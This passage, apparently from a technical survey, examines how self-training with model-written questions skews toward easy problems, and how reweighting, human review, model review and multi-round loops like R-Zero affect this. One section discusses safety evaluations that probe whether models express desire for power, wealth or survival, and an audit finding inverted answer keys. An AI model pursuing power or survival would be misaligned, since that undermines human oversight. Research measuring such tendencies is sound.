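| Ordinary loop | 40.98% | 41.36% | 48.32% | 49.60% |
| Threshold clipping | 41.78% | 42.43% | 49.36% | 47.94% |
| Repeat-based padding | 42.78% | 42.28% | 49.99% | 51.86% |
| Adaptive-weighted resampling | 42.47% | 41.96% | 49.11% | 49.08% |
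| Guided resampling | 42.33% | 43.94% | 50.84% | 50.03% |

Repeat-based padding is the most informative of these because it adds no new answers, so any gain must come from the balance between easy and hard questions. The test with reference solutions could not establish this. Padding improved on the ordinary loop in all four settings, by 0.9 to 2.3 points, which is modest compared with the 7 to 10 points that the ordinary loop had already added.

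The arithmetic also explains how much padding can raise the share of hard questions. Padding makes every solved question count equally, so a question's expected weight changes from *kp* to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the chance that it was solved at least once. In the worked example, this raises the hard questions' share from 1.7% to 7.8%. For Qwen2-VL-7B with 16 samples, padding raised the hardest level's share from 1.5% to 6.6% and lowered the easiest level's from 51.1% to 24.8%. If the levels are equal in size, roughly three quarters of the hardest problems still had no correct answer to copy.

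Re-balancing can also reduce performance. At 16 samples, InternVL2.5-4B did worse with either threshold clipping or adaptive-weighted resampling than with the ordinary loop. Clipping discards correct answers, and resampling concentrates on questions the model usually fails. Too much copying also lowers accuracy. When Guo and colleagues pooled 80 samples per question for Qwen2-VL-7B and padded the result with copies, average accuracy fell from 41.33% to 39.00%.

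### What it costs to sample hard questions more

Tong and colleagues corrected the skew toward easy questions by sampling until each question had enough different correct answers. Their Uniform strategy set the target at 40 for every question. Their Prop2Diff strategy set it in proportion to the question's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open model trained for mathematics, generated all the answers to the GSM8K and MATH training questions. The researchers then trained four models on about 590,000 examples and compared them with models trained on an ordinary filtered set of the same size.

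| Model trained | Ordinary filtering | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two general models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gained an average of 4.5 points from Prop2Diff across six mathematics tests, and nearly 7 on MATH alone. But a specialist model wrote the answers, so for these two models the method is a form of distillation. DeepSeekMath-7B comes closest to self-training because it belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the answers, and it gained only 1.1 points on average. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these questions, and would therefore benefit more from new questions than from new answers to old ones.

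Accuracy on MATH barely changed when one correct answer was added for each hard question that ordinary filtering had left without any. On the easy problems of GSM8K, similarly guaranteeing one answer per question in a small dataset raised accuracy by about 8 points. Hard problems seem to need many worked solutions before a model learns from them.

Uniform and Prop2Diff both require a lot of sampling. With a limit of 2,048 attempts per question, over 90% of questions reached the Uniform target after about 5 million samples in total. Prop2Diff needed a limit of at least 8,000 attempts and more than 15 million samples to reach the same rate. In the actual experiments, getting more than 95% of questions to their targets took about 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on one Nvidia A100 chip. Tong and colleagues think that 85% or 90% might have worked nearly as well with much less computing,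 but they did not test this. They also point out that other developers can reuse the finished dataset. A loop that generates fresh data every round has to repeat the sampling each time.

Later methods aim to use fewer attempts on questions that don't need them. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives every question two attempts, those still unsolved another ten, and the remainder a hundred more. By the formula above, a question with *p* = 0.05 would use about 65 attempts on average and an easy one with *p* = 0.9 only about two. This solves more questions with little compute, but a question skips the later stages once it has been solved, so hard questions may still have only one or two correct answers each.

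### Does reinforcement learning have the same problem?

Success rates shape reinforcement learning too. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) worked out what different ways of weighting the answers maximise. If every correct answer counts equally, training raises the average success rate, *p*, over all questions. If every solved question counts equally, it raises roughly the average of log *p*. The slope of log *p* is 1/*p*, so a small rise in *p* counts 20 times as much at *p* = 0.05 as it would under the plain average, but only 1.1 times as much at *p* = 0.9. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, comes close to maximising the arcsine of √*p*, which gives extra weight to questions with success rates near 0 or 1.

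Davis and Recht see no reason in principle to prefer any of these to the plain average, because a flexible enough model, trained to the optimum, would answer every question correctly under all of them. On this view, re-balancing affects the course of training, but it changes the result only if training stops early or if improving on some questions makes the model worse on others.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that training a model on questions it could already solve made correct answers to other questions less likely. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, and most of the learning signal came from questions the models could already solve. Average accuracy rose steadily, but pass@256, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 256 samples, fell below the starting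 model's level after about 300 training steps. Pass@*k* improved when the researchers trained only on questions with a low success rate and added a penalty for forgetting the original model's correct answers, though the penalty may account for some of that gain.

The hardest questions are not always the best use of a batch, since they offer little contrast between right and wrong answers. *DARE* (2026) measures this contrast by the variance of the reward, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's success rate on a question. The variance is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.05 at *p* = 0.05. The method therefore samples medium questions most often, but keeps some easy ones so the model doesn't forget easy skills and some hard ones so it continues to train on difficult problems.

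Questions written by models often fall outside this middle range. In *SwS* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B wrote competition-style problems aimed at the weaknesses of four solvers with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Only about 35% of the problems had a success rate between 25% and 75%. The two largest groups were problems the solver always got right and problems it always got wrong, and the method discarded both. *Uni-OPD* (2026) describes a similar U-shaped distribution, with most questions at the two extremes, in some of its training sources. In others, most questions are easy and harder ones are progressively rarer. For the U-shaped sources, it samples more of the questions that the model gets right in one to seven of eight attempts.

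Favouring hard questions can still help. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains a model on model-written optimisation problems. Drawing easy, medium and hard problems in the ratio 2:3:5 worked better than favouring either of the other groups, and favouring easy problems hurt most on the more difficult tests. The best mix probably depends on how hard the "hard" group is. Eight samples include at least one correct answer 83% of the time for a question with *p* = 0.2, but only 8% of the time for one with *p* = 0.01.

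### Questions the solver almost never gets right

All these methods copy or give extra weight to correct answers that the solver already produces. At *p* = 0 there are none, since the expected number of correct answers, *kp*, and the chance of at least one, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, are both zero for any *k*. *ANCORA* (2026) counts a single success in eight samples eight times as heavily as usual, but its average update still contains the factor 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of samples, so it is also zero at *p* = 0. Davis and Recht conclude more generally that no version of the algorithm can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. The solver can't learn from such a question until training on other questions raises its success rate or it gets outside help.

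In practice, a developer can't easily tell whether a question's success rate *p* is zero or just very small. A language model gives almost any text some probability, however tiny, although common sampling settings cut off the least likely words and can make *p* exactly zero. If the model fails 64 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The same run of failures occurs if the question is invalid or its reference answer is wrong. A method that samples until it succeeds will use the most samples on these questions.

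The benefit of more sampling depends on how many questions have success rates close to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested the Pythia models, an older and weaker family, with repeated attempts at 128 MATH problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Across the whole set, the unsolved share fell much more slowly because many problems had extremely small success rates. It fell roughly as *k*^−*b*, where *k* is the number of attempts and *b* is a constant. If *b* were 0.5, each halving of the unsolved share would take four times as many attempts. By contrast, Tong and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, which could solve over 90% of a sample of MATH test problems within a little more than 100 attempts, so more sampling could yield correct answers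 to most of its hard questions.

When a model rarely solves a problem through repeated sampling, asking it for different approaches may work better than sampling again. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) collected 1,833 programming problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Four ordinary samples per problem solved 42 of them. With their method, GROOT, the model first draws up a tree of possible approaches and then writes a program for each of four different branches. This solved 155 problems. They estimate that ordinary sampling would need about 26 attempts per problem to match this, even with more randomness.

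Balancing easy and hard problems in the training data has a limited effect on its own. Every training set in this experiment contained only hard problems, so easy ones could not crowd them out. Yet training on the correct answers from 64 ordinary samples raised pass@64 on hard problems from two other benchmarks only from 5.2% to 6.5%. Training on GROOT's correct answers from four samples raised it to 15.5%, and training on its incorrect answers alone still raised it to 12.8%. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning to try more approaches, which filtering for correct answers does not encourage. But when Gurung and colleagues grouped the problems by the benchmarks' own difficulty ratings, performance in the hardest classes stayed about the same whichever training data they used.

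## Does checking by people remove the bias toward easy questions?

People who review the questions before training can catch many invalid ones, but they do much less to reduce the bias toward easy questions. They can only choose among questions the model has already written, and they often can't tell which of those are hard for a model.

### What a filter can change

In the notation of the coverage argument, the questions left after review follow a distribution proportional to *q*(*x*)*a*(*x*), where *a*(*x*) is now the chance that a reviewer accepts question *x*. If the model never writes a question, *q*(*x*) is zero, so the product is zero even if a reviewer would accept it. Review can therefore make some questions more common relative to others, but it can't add questions the model never writes.

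Checking by people can make the bias toward easy questions worse, even if reviewers are right about every question they reject. Suppose 5% of a pool of 1,000 questions are hard. Reviewers keep 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, because a question with more steps has more places for a mistake. That leaves 855 easy questions and 30 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 5% to about 3.4%. These rates are invented, but the invalid questions that Balepur and colleagues examined tended to need more steps than the valid ones.

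Only the ratio between the two acceptance rates affects the mix. Stricter reviewers who kept 45% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones would also end up with 3.4%. To raise the hard share to 20%, reviewers would have to accept hard questions 4.75 times as often as easy ones, for example 90% against 19%. They would first have to know which questions were hard, and they would then discard more than three quarters of the pool, most of it valid.

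When reviewers correct answers as well as filter, the solver can learn from answers it could not have produced. Correcting the answers does not change the set of questions, though.

### A test with human-written counterparts

Researchers need to compare questions that people and a model wrote to the same specification to find out what review for validity misses. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) made this comparison in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* by having GPT-4 Turbo recreate parts of two human-written reading benchmarks, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what follows from a negated statement, and DROP requires counting, comparison or arithmetic over a passage. Both take their passages from Wikipedia.

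Both benchmarks also contain edits, which are small changes to a passage or question that test whether a model follows the text. In one CondaQA passage, a man has lost nearly all his possessions in a fire except a guitar and a car. The edit adds the guitar to the losses, which changes the answer to a question about whether he could still use the guitar afterward.

Gill and colleagues needed many attempts to get valid questions from GPT-4 Turbo. The instructions given to the original crowd workers made poor prompts, and with early versions of new prompts, only 37.5% of the CondaQA questions and 25% of the DROP questions were valid. The researchers then had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of checks run by the same model. With the final prompts, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid,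 in samples of 100 or slightly more. The DROP prompt had scored 100% in a trial of 16 questions, so the small trial overstated its quality.

Sixteen researchers and doctoral students in language processing compared generated items with human-written ones, side by side and in random order. They imagined that they were building a benchmark and picked the item that better met its specification. Each of six kinds of item had about 31 comparisons, and the generated version won more often than it lost in five of them, mostly by small margins. On CondaQA questions it won 35.5% of comparisons and lost 32.3%, a difference of one comparison. On DROP questions it won 25.0% and lost 18.8%, and the participants rated most of the remaining pairs equally good. They clearly preferred the human version only for DROP edits that add a reasoning step to a question.

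Gill and colleagues think the generated items did well because they were simpler and followed the guidelines closely. The crowd workers had interpreted the guidelines more loosely and added flourishes, which looked like small flaws next to the cleaner generated items.

The researchers then compared the difficulty of the two versions. They used only generated items that one of them had judged valid, and dropped any question on which no two of the three paid annotators gave the same answer. They tested seven models on both versions. On DROP, every model scored significantly higher on the generated questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored 74.3 on the human-written questions and 90.9 on the generated ones, on a 100-point F1 scale that measures overlap with the reference answer.

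On CondaQA, most models also scored higher on the generated version, but Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on the human version. Both did much worse on the generated edits that undo a negation, and Gill and colleagues found no pattern in the responses that explained this. The models also ranked differently on the two versions, so the generated benchmark was not simply an easier copy of the original.

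The size of the gap is uncertain because the samples were small, with 44 to 59 generated questions for CondaQA and 50 to 66 for DROP. The human-written DROP sample was also unusually hard. o3-mini scored 84.3 on the larger set of original questions from which that sample was drawn. Its score on the generated questions is less than 7 points above that figure, compared with nearly 17 points above its score on the sample.

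DROP's rules may explain some of the remaining difference in difficulty. Its crowd workers had to write questions that BiDAF, an early reading-comprehension model, could not answer, and Gill and colleagues did not require this of GPT-4 Turbo. However, both human-written benchmarks were public, so some models may have seen the questions during training, which would make the human-written questions look easier than they are.

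A gap in difficulty remained after people checked the questions, but the experiment compares only the two finished datasets, so it can't show whether the checking widened that gap. The model's own filters may also have contributed. Gill and colleagues suggest that breaking the task into small, separately checked steps may have made the questions both more valid and easier for models.

The result comes from test questions, so applying it to training data is an inference. Flawed questions do more damage in a test than in a training set, as Self-Instruct's noisy data showed. But if a model already answers a reviewed question correctly, further training on that question will improve the model little, and the review will not have shown that the model could already answer it.

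### Why difficulty is hard to see

Reviewers can check a question's validity against written rules, but its difficulty for a model is harder to judge from the text. Length is one clue, since the human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18. But a researcher looking for clear questions that follow the guidelines may well prefer the shorter ones.

Reviewers could instead judge a question by how hard they find it themselves, which partly predicts how hard it is for a model. In a set of French trivia questions described in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models averaged 60% on questions labelled for beginners, 52% on the middle level and 48% on those for experts. But on the topics where models were weakest, they were close to guessing at every level, while five French speakers did gradually worse from the beginner level to the expert level. A beginner's question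 on such a topic looks easy to a reviewer but is a hard case for the model.

Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, found a similar mismatch with Japanese quiz questions. Models had more trouble than people when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, and they also struggled with numerical answers. A reviewer who knew about these weaknesses could look for them, but someone has to discover them first by testing models.

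A model's own difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard its questions are for students. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) examined 378 questions that a model had written for data science courses and labelled easy, medium or hard. The labels mostly tracked the length of the text and the type of thinking the model had assigned to the question, such as recall or analysis. The correlation between label and assigned type was 0.90, but the model had produced both together, so this isn't evidence of how students would do. When lecturers used such questions in class, about 70% of the questions were answered correctly by every student who responded.

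Reviewers face a related problem with answers, because a weak model that imitates a stronger one's style can mislead them about its ability.

### When models replace the reviewers

Human review is slow and expensive, so developers often give the job to another language model. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tests how this affects a benchmark. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one of them labeled acceptable. A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

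Tang and Qu used 348 English sentence pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12 native speakers. The datasets include each person's judgement, so they could compare a model reviewer with one, three or five people, using the remaining judges as the standard. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna reviewed the pairs in two ways. In one, the model chose the better sentence of each pair. In the other, it rated every sentence separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers flagged a pair if the sentence labelled acceptable did not get the higher rating.

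When choosing between the English sentences, the models agreed with the majority of the judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people (93.4%). But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label at least half the judges rejected, while a single person caught 47%. About 95% of the labels were sound, so a reviewer that approves almost everything will score well on agreement. The English set had only 19 bad pairs, so these detection rates are rough.

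Tang and Qu then ran the test on ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They had decided in advance to use Gemini's ratings as the main filter. Among pairs whose label most people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those the filter flagged than on those it accepted. Removing everything the filter flagged raised their accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random.

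In one French pair, 92% of the human judges preferred a sentence with the word "copinages" to the same sentence with "plugs". Only two of the ten tested models agreed with them, and six of the seven model filters (three models reviewing in two ways, plus a majority vote) flagged the pair. Deleting it would have removed evidence of a real difference between the models and native speakers. Tang and Qu suggest that reviewing models and tested models share such preferences because they learned from similar text, but did not test this. In the selection argument's terms, *a*(*x*) was lower for valid questions that the models got wrong.

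Human reviewers also have this bias. In a follow-up analysis, Tang and Qu treated a few judges as reviewers and used the others to decide which labels had support.

| Reviewer | Share of supported pairs flagged | How much harder the flagged pairs were |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 11.4% | 13.7 points |
| Majority of three people | 5.9% | 21.7 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, by rating | 19.4% | 19.5 points |
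| Majority of three models, by choice | 4.3% | 32.2 points |

People also tended to reject pairs that the tested models found hard. The main model filter did more damage than checking by three people because it rejected over three times as many good pairs. The three-model vote flagged few pairs, but those were especially hard. On the French set, the tested models scored 3.4 points higher after model filtering than after human filtering. On the English set, their average score was the same after either filter.

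Tang and Qu repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs, with all procedures fixed beforehand. The supported pairs that the main filter flagged were 13.4 points harder, and removing all its flagged pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random removal. The human-filtered and model-filtered versions again gave about the same average. The bias in what models reject therefore appeared in three languages, but filtering with a model was clearly worse than filtering with people in only one.

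All the tested models were small, and the task was narrow. A self-training loop could be more prone to the problem, since the same network is often both reviewer and solver. The automatic consistency filters in many loops carry a similar risk.

### Spot checks on safety questions

An early large-scale use of model-written tests was in an AI safety paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022). One part of it contained about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as whether a model's answers express a desire for power, wealth or survival. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and an early version of Claude wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked.

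*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 audit from a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested two later models on the human-written and model-written questions. If both sets measured the same tendency, a model should respond to them similarly. But the rate of worrying answers differed between the sets by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

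Some of this came from plain errors. The model-written set included records with no question, questions that appeared ten times or more, and answer options marked "(CORRECT)". The answer keys for the categories on power and wealth were inverted. An inverted key alone would turn a 12% rate into 88%, so the extreme case may reflect faulty labels more than the content of the questions. Carefully reading even a few questions in those categories should have exposed the inverted keys.

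Other differences were harder to notice. When the auditors converted the power-seeking questions into numerical representations of their meaning, a simple classifier could separate the human-written questions from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy. Yet the auditors had difficulty telling the two apart when they read a random sample. As with CondaQA and DROP, the difference was clear across the whole set but hard to see in individual questions.

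The human-written questions also had flaws. GPT-4o mini, which graded all the questions for quality, gave the human-written ones an average of 7.2 out of 10 and the model-written ones 8.1. People had also concentrated on certain themes, including the American presidency. When the auditors had a newer model write questions on those themes, the gap in responses shrank to 2 or 3 points. They left those themes out of their final dataset to avoid copying the human writers' narrow choice of topics.

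The audit shows that a dataset can pass spot checks even when its overall results differ sharply from those of its human-written counterpart. It cannot show a bias toward easy questions, because these questions measure a tendency and most have no correct answer.

### Letting people rewrite the questions

The selection argument applies to reviewers who only accept or reject. A reviewer who rewrites a question can turn it into one that the model would rarely or never have written, so rewriting can change *q* itself. For WANLI, a 2022 dataset by Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, a model wrote examples for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers labeled the examples and could also revise them.

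How much human checking helps with hard cases depends on what the workers are trying to fix. If they only repair grammar and ambiguity, the rewritten question will usually be about as difficult as the original. To make questions harder for a model, they need to see which ones it gets wrong. In the process Gill and colleagues describe, researchers would generate questions, have people validate them, pay at least three people to answer each one, test models on the result, and repeat until the questions were as difficult as a human-written set. Collecting answers for their own small experiment had already cost $1,744, so they consider this process impractical on a larger scale.

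### Selecting the questions that models fail

Developers can measure difficulty directly by having models attempt the questions. *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for programming problems in 20 languages. DeepSeek-V3 turned each snippet of real code into a self-contained solution and wrote test inputs, and a sandbox ran the solution to obtain the correct outputs. After that, the model wrote a problem to match. Like the Lua interpreter in Schröder's experiment, the sandbox supplies answers that don't depend on a model solving the problem.

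Chou and colleagues then applied two filters. First, they had a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt each problem ten times and discarded any that it solved every time, about a quarter of the Python problems. They then used DeepSeek-R1 to look for mismatches between each problem and its tests. The table shows how five models did after each stage on a sample of 3,600 problems in six languages.

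| Model | Before filtering | After removing easy problems | After removing apparent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

Removing easy problems lowered scores by 18 to 23 points. The filter added no hard problems, but it re-weighted the pool so that the existing ones made up a larger share. The check for faults then raised scores by 5 to 7.5 points. No solver can pass tests that contradict the problem's description, so deleting such problems should raise scores. The reviewing model may also have rejected sound problems that models find hard, as in Tang and Qu's experiment, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

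The risk of this approach is that the problems no model solves include both the hardest and the broken ones. Six professional annotators checked the final benchmark in the same six languages and judged 87.6% of the problems valid. The tested models together solved 66.9%, leaving 33.1% unsolved. If every faulty problem was among the unsolved ones, about 37% of those were faulty. Most would still be valid, but a developer who collected only the unsolved problems would have a far noisier set than the 87.6% figure suggests. The annotators also saw DeepSeek-R1's assessment while they worked, which may have influenced their judgement.

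The most common fault was an incomplete description, such as one that omitted a class name the tests required. Chou and colleagues also made a smaller version of the benchmark from problems that models had solved at least twice. This removes most of the impossible problems, but it also removes any valid problem that no current model can solve.

Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026), in *ARCH-B*, used both model failure and closer human review to select questions. Their questions, each with four options, ask which photographs, floor plans and other drawings show the same building. A program built 2,200 of them from property listings and architecture websites, so the correct answers came from those records. Four models attempted every question, and the researchers kept the 1,013 that at most two answered correctly. Two people then reviewed these and rejected any question that had the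 wrong type of image, had duplicate images, or seemed unsolvable to either of them. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| Screening models that answered correctly | Questions before review | Questions in the final set | Share kept | Other models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 147 | 33 | 22% | 28.65% |
| 1 of 4 | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41.38% |
| 2 of 4 | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59.02% |

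Here the acceptance rate falls as difficulty rises, as in the invented example above. The hardest group fell from 14.5% of the questions before review to 9.3% afterwards. Some of this drop may come from the researchers' efforts to balance the final set. The reviewers could also see how many screening models had failed each question, which may have made them more suspicious of the hardest ones. Many of the hardest questions may also have been faulty. When all four models fail a question, that is evidence both that it is hard and that it contains an error, so a reviewer who applies the same standard to every question should reject more of the hardest ones.

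The questions that survived were also hard for models other than the four used for screening. Those models' accuracy followed the same order, and every question was answered correctly by at least one of the 25 models in the full evaluation. Accuracy in the hardest group was 28.65%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, though some models scored low partly because they failed to answer in the required format.

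The candidate questions in ARCH-B were ones that models got wrong, and people judged whether each was solvable. People could not have picked these candidates by their own sense of difficulty. Paid participants without architectural training averaged 35.35%, against 83.90% for the best model, and the difficulty rankings of the 11 question types for people and for models were only weakly correlated (0.33).

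Both projects also had correct answers from outside the solver, which a self-training loop often lacks for the questions its solver fails.

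## What happens when the loop runs for many rounds?

Self-Instruct ran the loop once, but later systems repeat it for several rounds. The questions can get harder as the solver improves, but errors can also build up, because a flaw that passes the checks in one round affects the model that does the checking in the next. R-Zero, one of the most closely studied of these systems, starts from a base model with no outside questions or answers, and it improves for one to three rounds before getting worse.

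### How R-Zero works

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one base model. One becomes the question writer and the other the solver, and they take turns training with GRPO. The writer's prompt asks for a new competition mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Each round has four steps:

1. The writer proposes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The share of answers that match the most common one is written *p̂*. The writer's reward is 1 − 2|*p̂* − ½|, which is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do.
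2. A penalty for repetition lowers this reward. A program groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of the word sequences that two texts share, and subtracts the fraction of the batch that falls into the question's own group.
3. After five training steps, the writer produces 8,000 questions and the solver again answers each ten times. A question stays if three to seven of the answers match the most common one, which becomes its pseudo-label, an answer treated as correct without any outside check.
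4. The solver trains for 15 steps. It earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

*p̂* measures how often the solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct. Suppose the solver answers "12" five times, "15" twice and something different each of the other three times, and the correct answer is 15. The success rate *p* is 0.2, but *p̂* is 0.5. The writer gets the full reward for this question, and the solver then trains to answer "12".

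On a hard case, the majority answer is almost certainly wrong, so if the question passes the filter, training makes a wrong answer more likely. If the solver gives the same wrong answer eight or more times out of ten, the filter drops the question, so the loop neither reinforces nor corrects the error. A question with two plausible readings may split the answers evenly, which also earns the writer the full reward.

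Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half with a lower bound on how much a solver can still learn from a question. The bound is proportional to *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), which is largest when *p̂* is one half. But what the solver can still learn is defined here as its distance from a model that earns the most reward, and in R-Zero such a model always gives the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.

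### Gains on easy and hard tests

The table shows how Qwen3-4B-Base, the main model in these experiments, did before training and after three rounds.

| Test | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| AMC (school competition) | 45.7% | 57.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Minerva | 38.2% | 52.9% |
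| AIME 2025 | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 13.4% |

The largest gains, of 11 to 15 points, came on tests where the model already got between 38% and 68% of the questions right. On the two AIME exams, the hardest tests, one score doubled and the other fell slightly.

Neither AIME change is strong evidence of a change in ability. Each exam has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the rise on AIME 2024 amounts to two problems. *G-Zero* (2026), a paper on a related self-training method for open-ended tasks, estimates the standard error on a 30-problem test at about 8 points for a model that scores 30%. The same calculation gives about 5.5 points for a model that scores 10%, although Huang and colleagues reduced the noise somewhat by averaging 32 answers per problem.

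Two later papers give different AIME figures for the same base model and method. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 10.9% to 12.7% on AIME 2024 and a fall from 6.2% to 4.3% on AIME 2025. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero for *Questioning the Questions* and found almost no change on AIME 2024 (10.7% to 10.8%) and a small rise on AIME 2025 (11.4% to 12.3%). The untrained model's score on AIME 2024 varies by four points across the three papers. Together, the papers provide no reliable evidence that R-Zero helped with the hardest problems, but the gains on the middle tests are much larger than this variation.

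Training the question writer accounts for part of the gain. When Huang and colleagues trained the solver on questions from an untrained writer, Qwen3-4B-Base still achieved about a third of the average gain it got with a trained writer, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base about two thirds.

### The decline after the first rounds

Huang and colleagues then continued to a fourth round with three sizes of Qwen3. The table shows each model's average score on the seven mathematics tests and the share of pseudo-labels that Gemini, an outside model, judged correct.

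| Round | 0.6B score | 0.6B labels correct | 1.7B score | 1.7B labels correct | 4B score | 4B labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | n/a | 32.7 | n/a | 42.6 | n/a |
| 1 | 27.4 | 70.6% | 39.2 | 69.4% | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 53.4% | 39.2 | 55.2% | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 25.1 | 50.8% | 37.0 | 52.2% | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 44.0% | 38.3 | 45.2% | 46.5 | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The smallest model peaked in that round and the 4B model in the third. After four rounds, all three models still scored above their starting points, but the 4B model did worse in longer runs. Li, He and colleagues found that its score fell to 42.9 by the fifth round, about where it began. In Li, Huang and colleagues' run, it fell to 34.6 by the tenth, more than 11 points below the base model.

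Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong pseudo-labels are not the only reason the models stop improving, and may not be the main one. Label accuracy does fall as the rounds go on. In a separate check of the 4B model's labels, with GPT-4o as the judge, it fell from 79% to 69% and then 63% over three rounds. It also fell steeply under the other judge, though the levels differed. But the fall in accuracy does not closely match the changes in the models' scores. The 0.6B model stopped improving after a round in which about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving with fewer than half correct.

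The researchers also found that the solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's, and took this as a sign that the questions were getting harder. They used GPT-4o's answers as the reference and assumed they were always right. The solver's score would also fall if more of the later questions had no correct answer.

The decline started sooner when one network both wrote and solved the questions. That version peaked after the first round, and by the third only 32.6% of its pseudo-labels were correct, compared with 48.8% when separate copies were used. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

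### Invalid and repeated questions

Li, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first five rounds of R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judge whether each was valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

R-Zero's filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to improve quality, since very low agreement often means that a question is badly posed. But the filter also removes every question on which eight or more answers agree, and many of those are probably valid but easy for the solver. It can also keep questions on which the solver's answers differ because the question is ambiguous or contradictory.

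In a larger set of R-Zero questions, drawn equally from the five rounds, GPT-5.6-Sol marked 1,317 as invalid. About 29% of these contradicted themselves, 28% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% lacked necessary information.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second, changing their difficulty as little as possible. Training on the repaired set raised the average score from 46.2 to 49.9, while training on the original set left it almost unchanged at 46.5. This is better evidence that invalid questions do harm than the parallel fall in validity and scores, although GPT-5.6-Sol is a stronger model and may have improved the questions in other ways.

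The questions were also repetitive. GPT-5.6-Sol sorted 200 of the filtered fifth-round questions by mathematical task, and the three most common tasks made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero uses BLEU, which compares wording, to group similar questions, and it penalizes the writer more for larger groups. This missed much of the repetition because it split the most common task into 22 groups. If a task filled 30% of a batch, the penalty would be 0.3 if all its versions were in one group, but only about 0.014 if they were spread evenly over 22.

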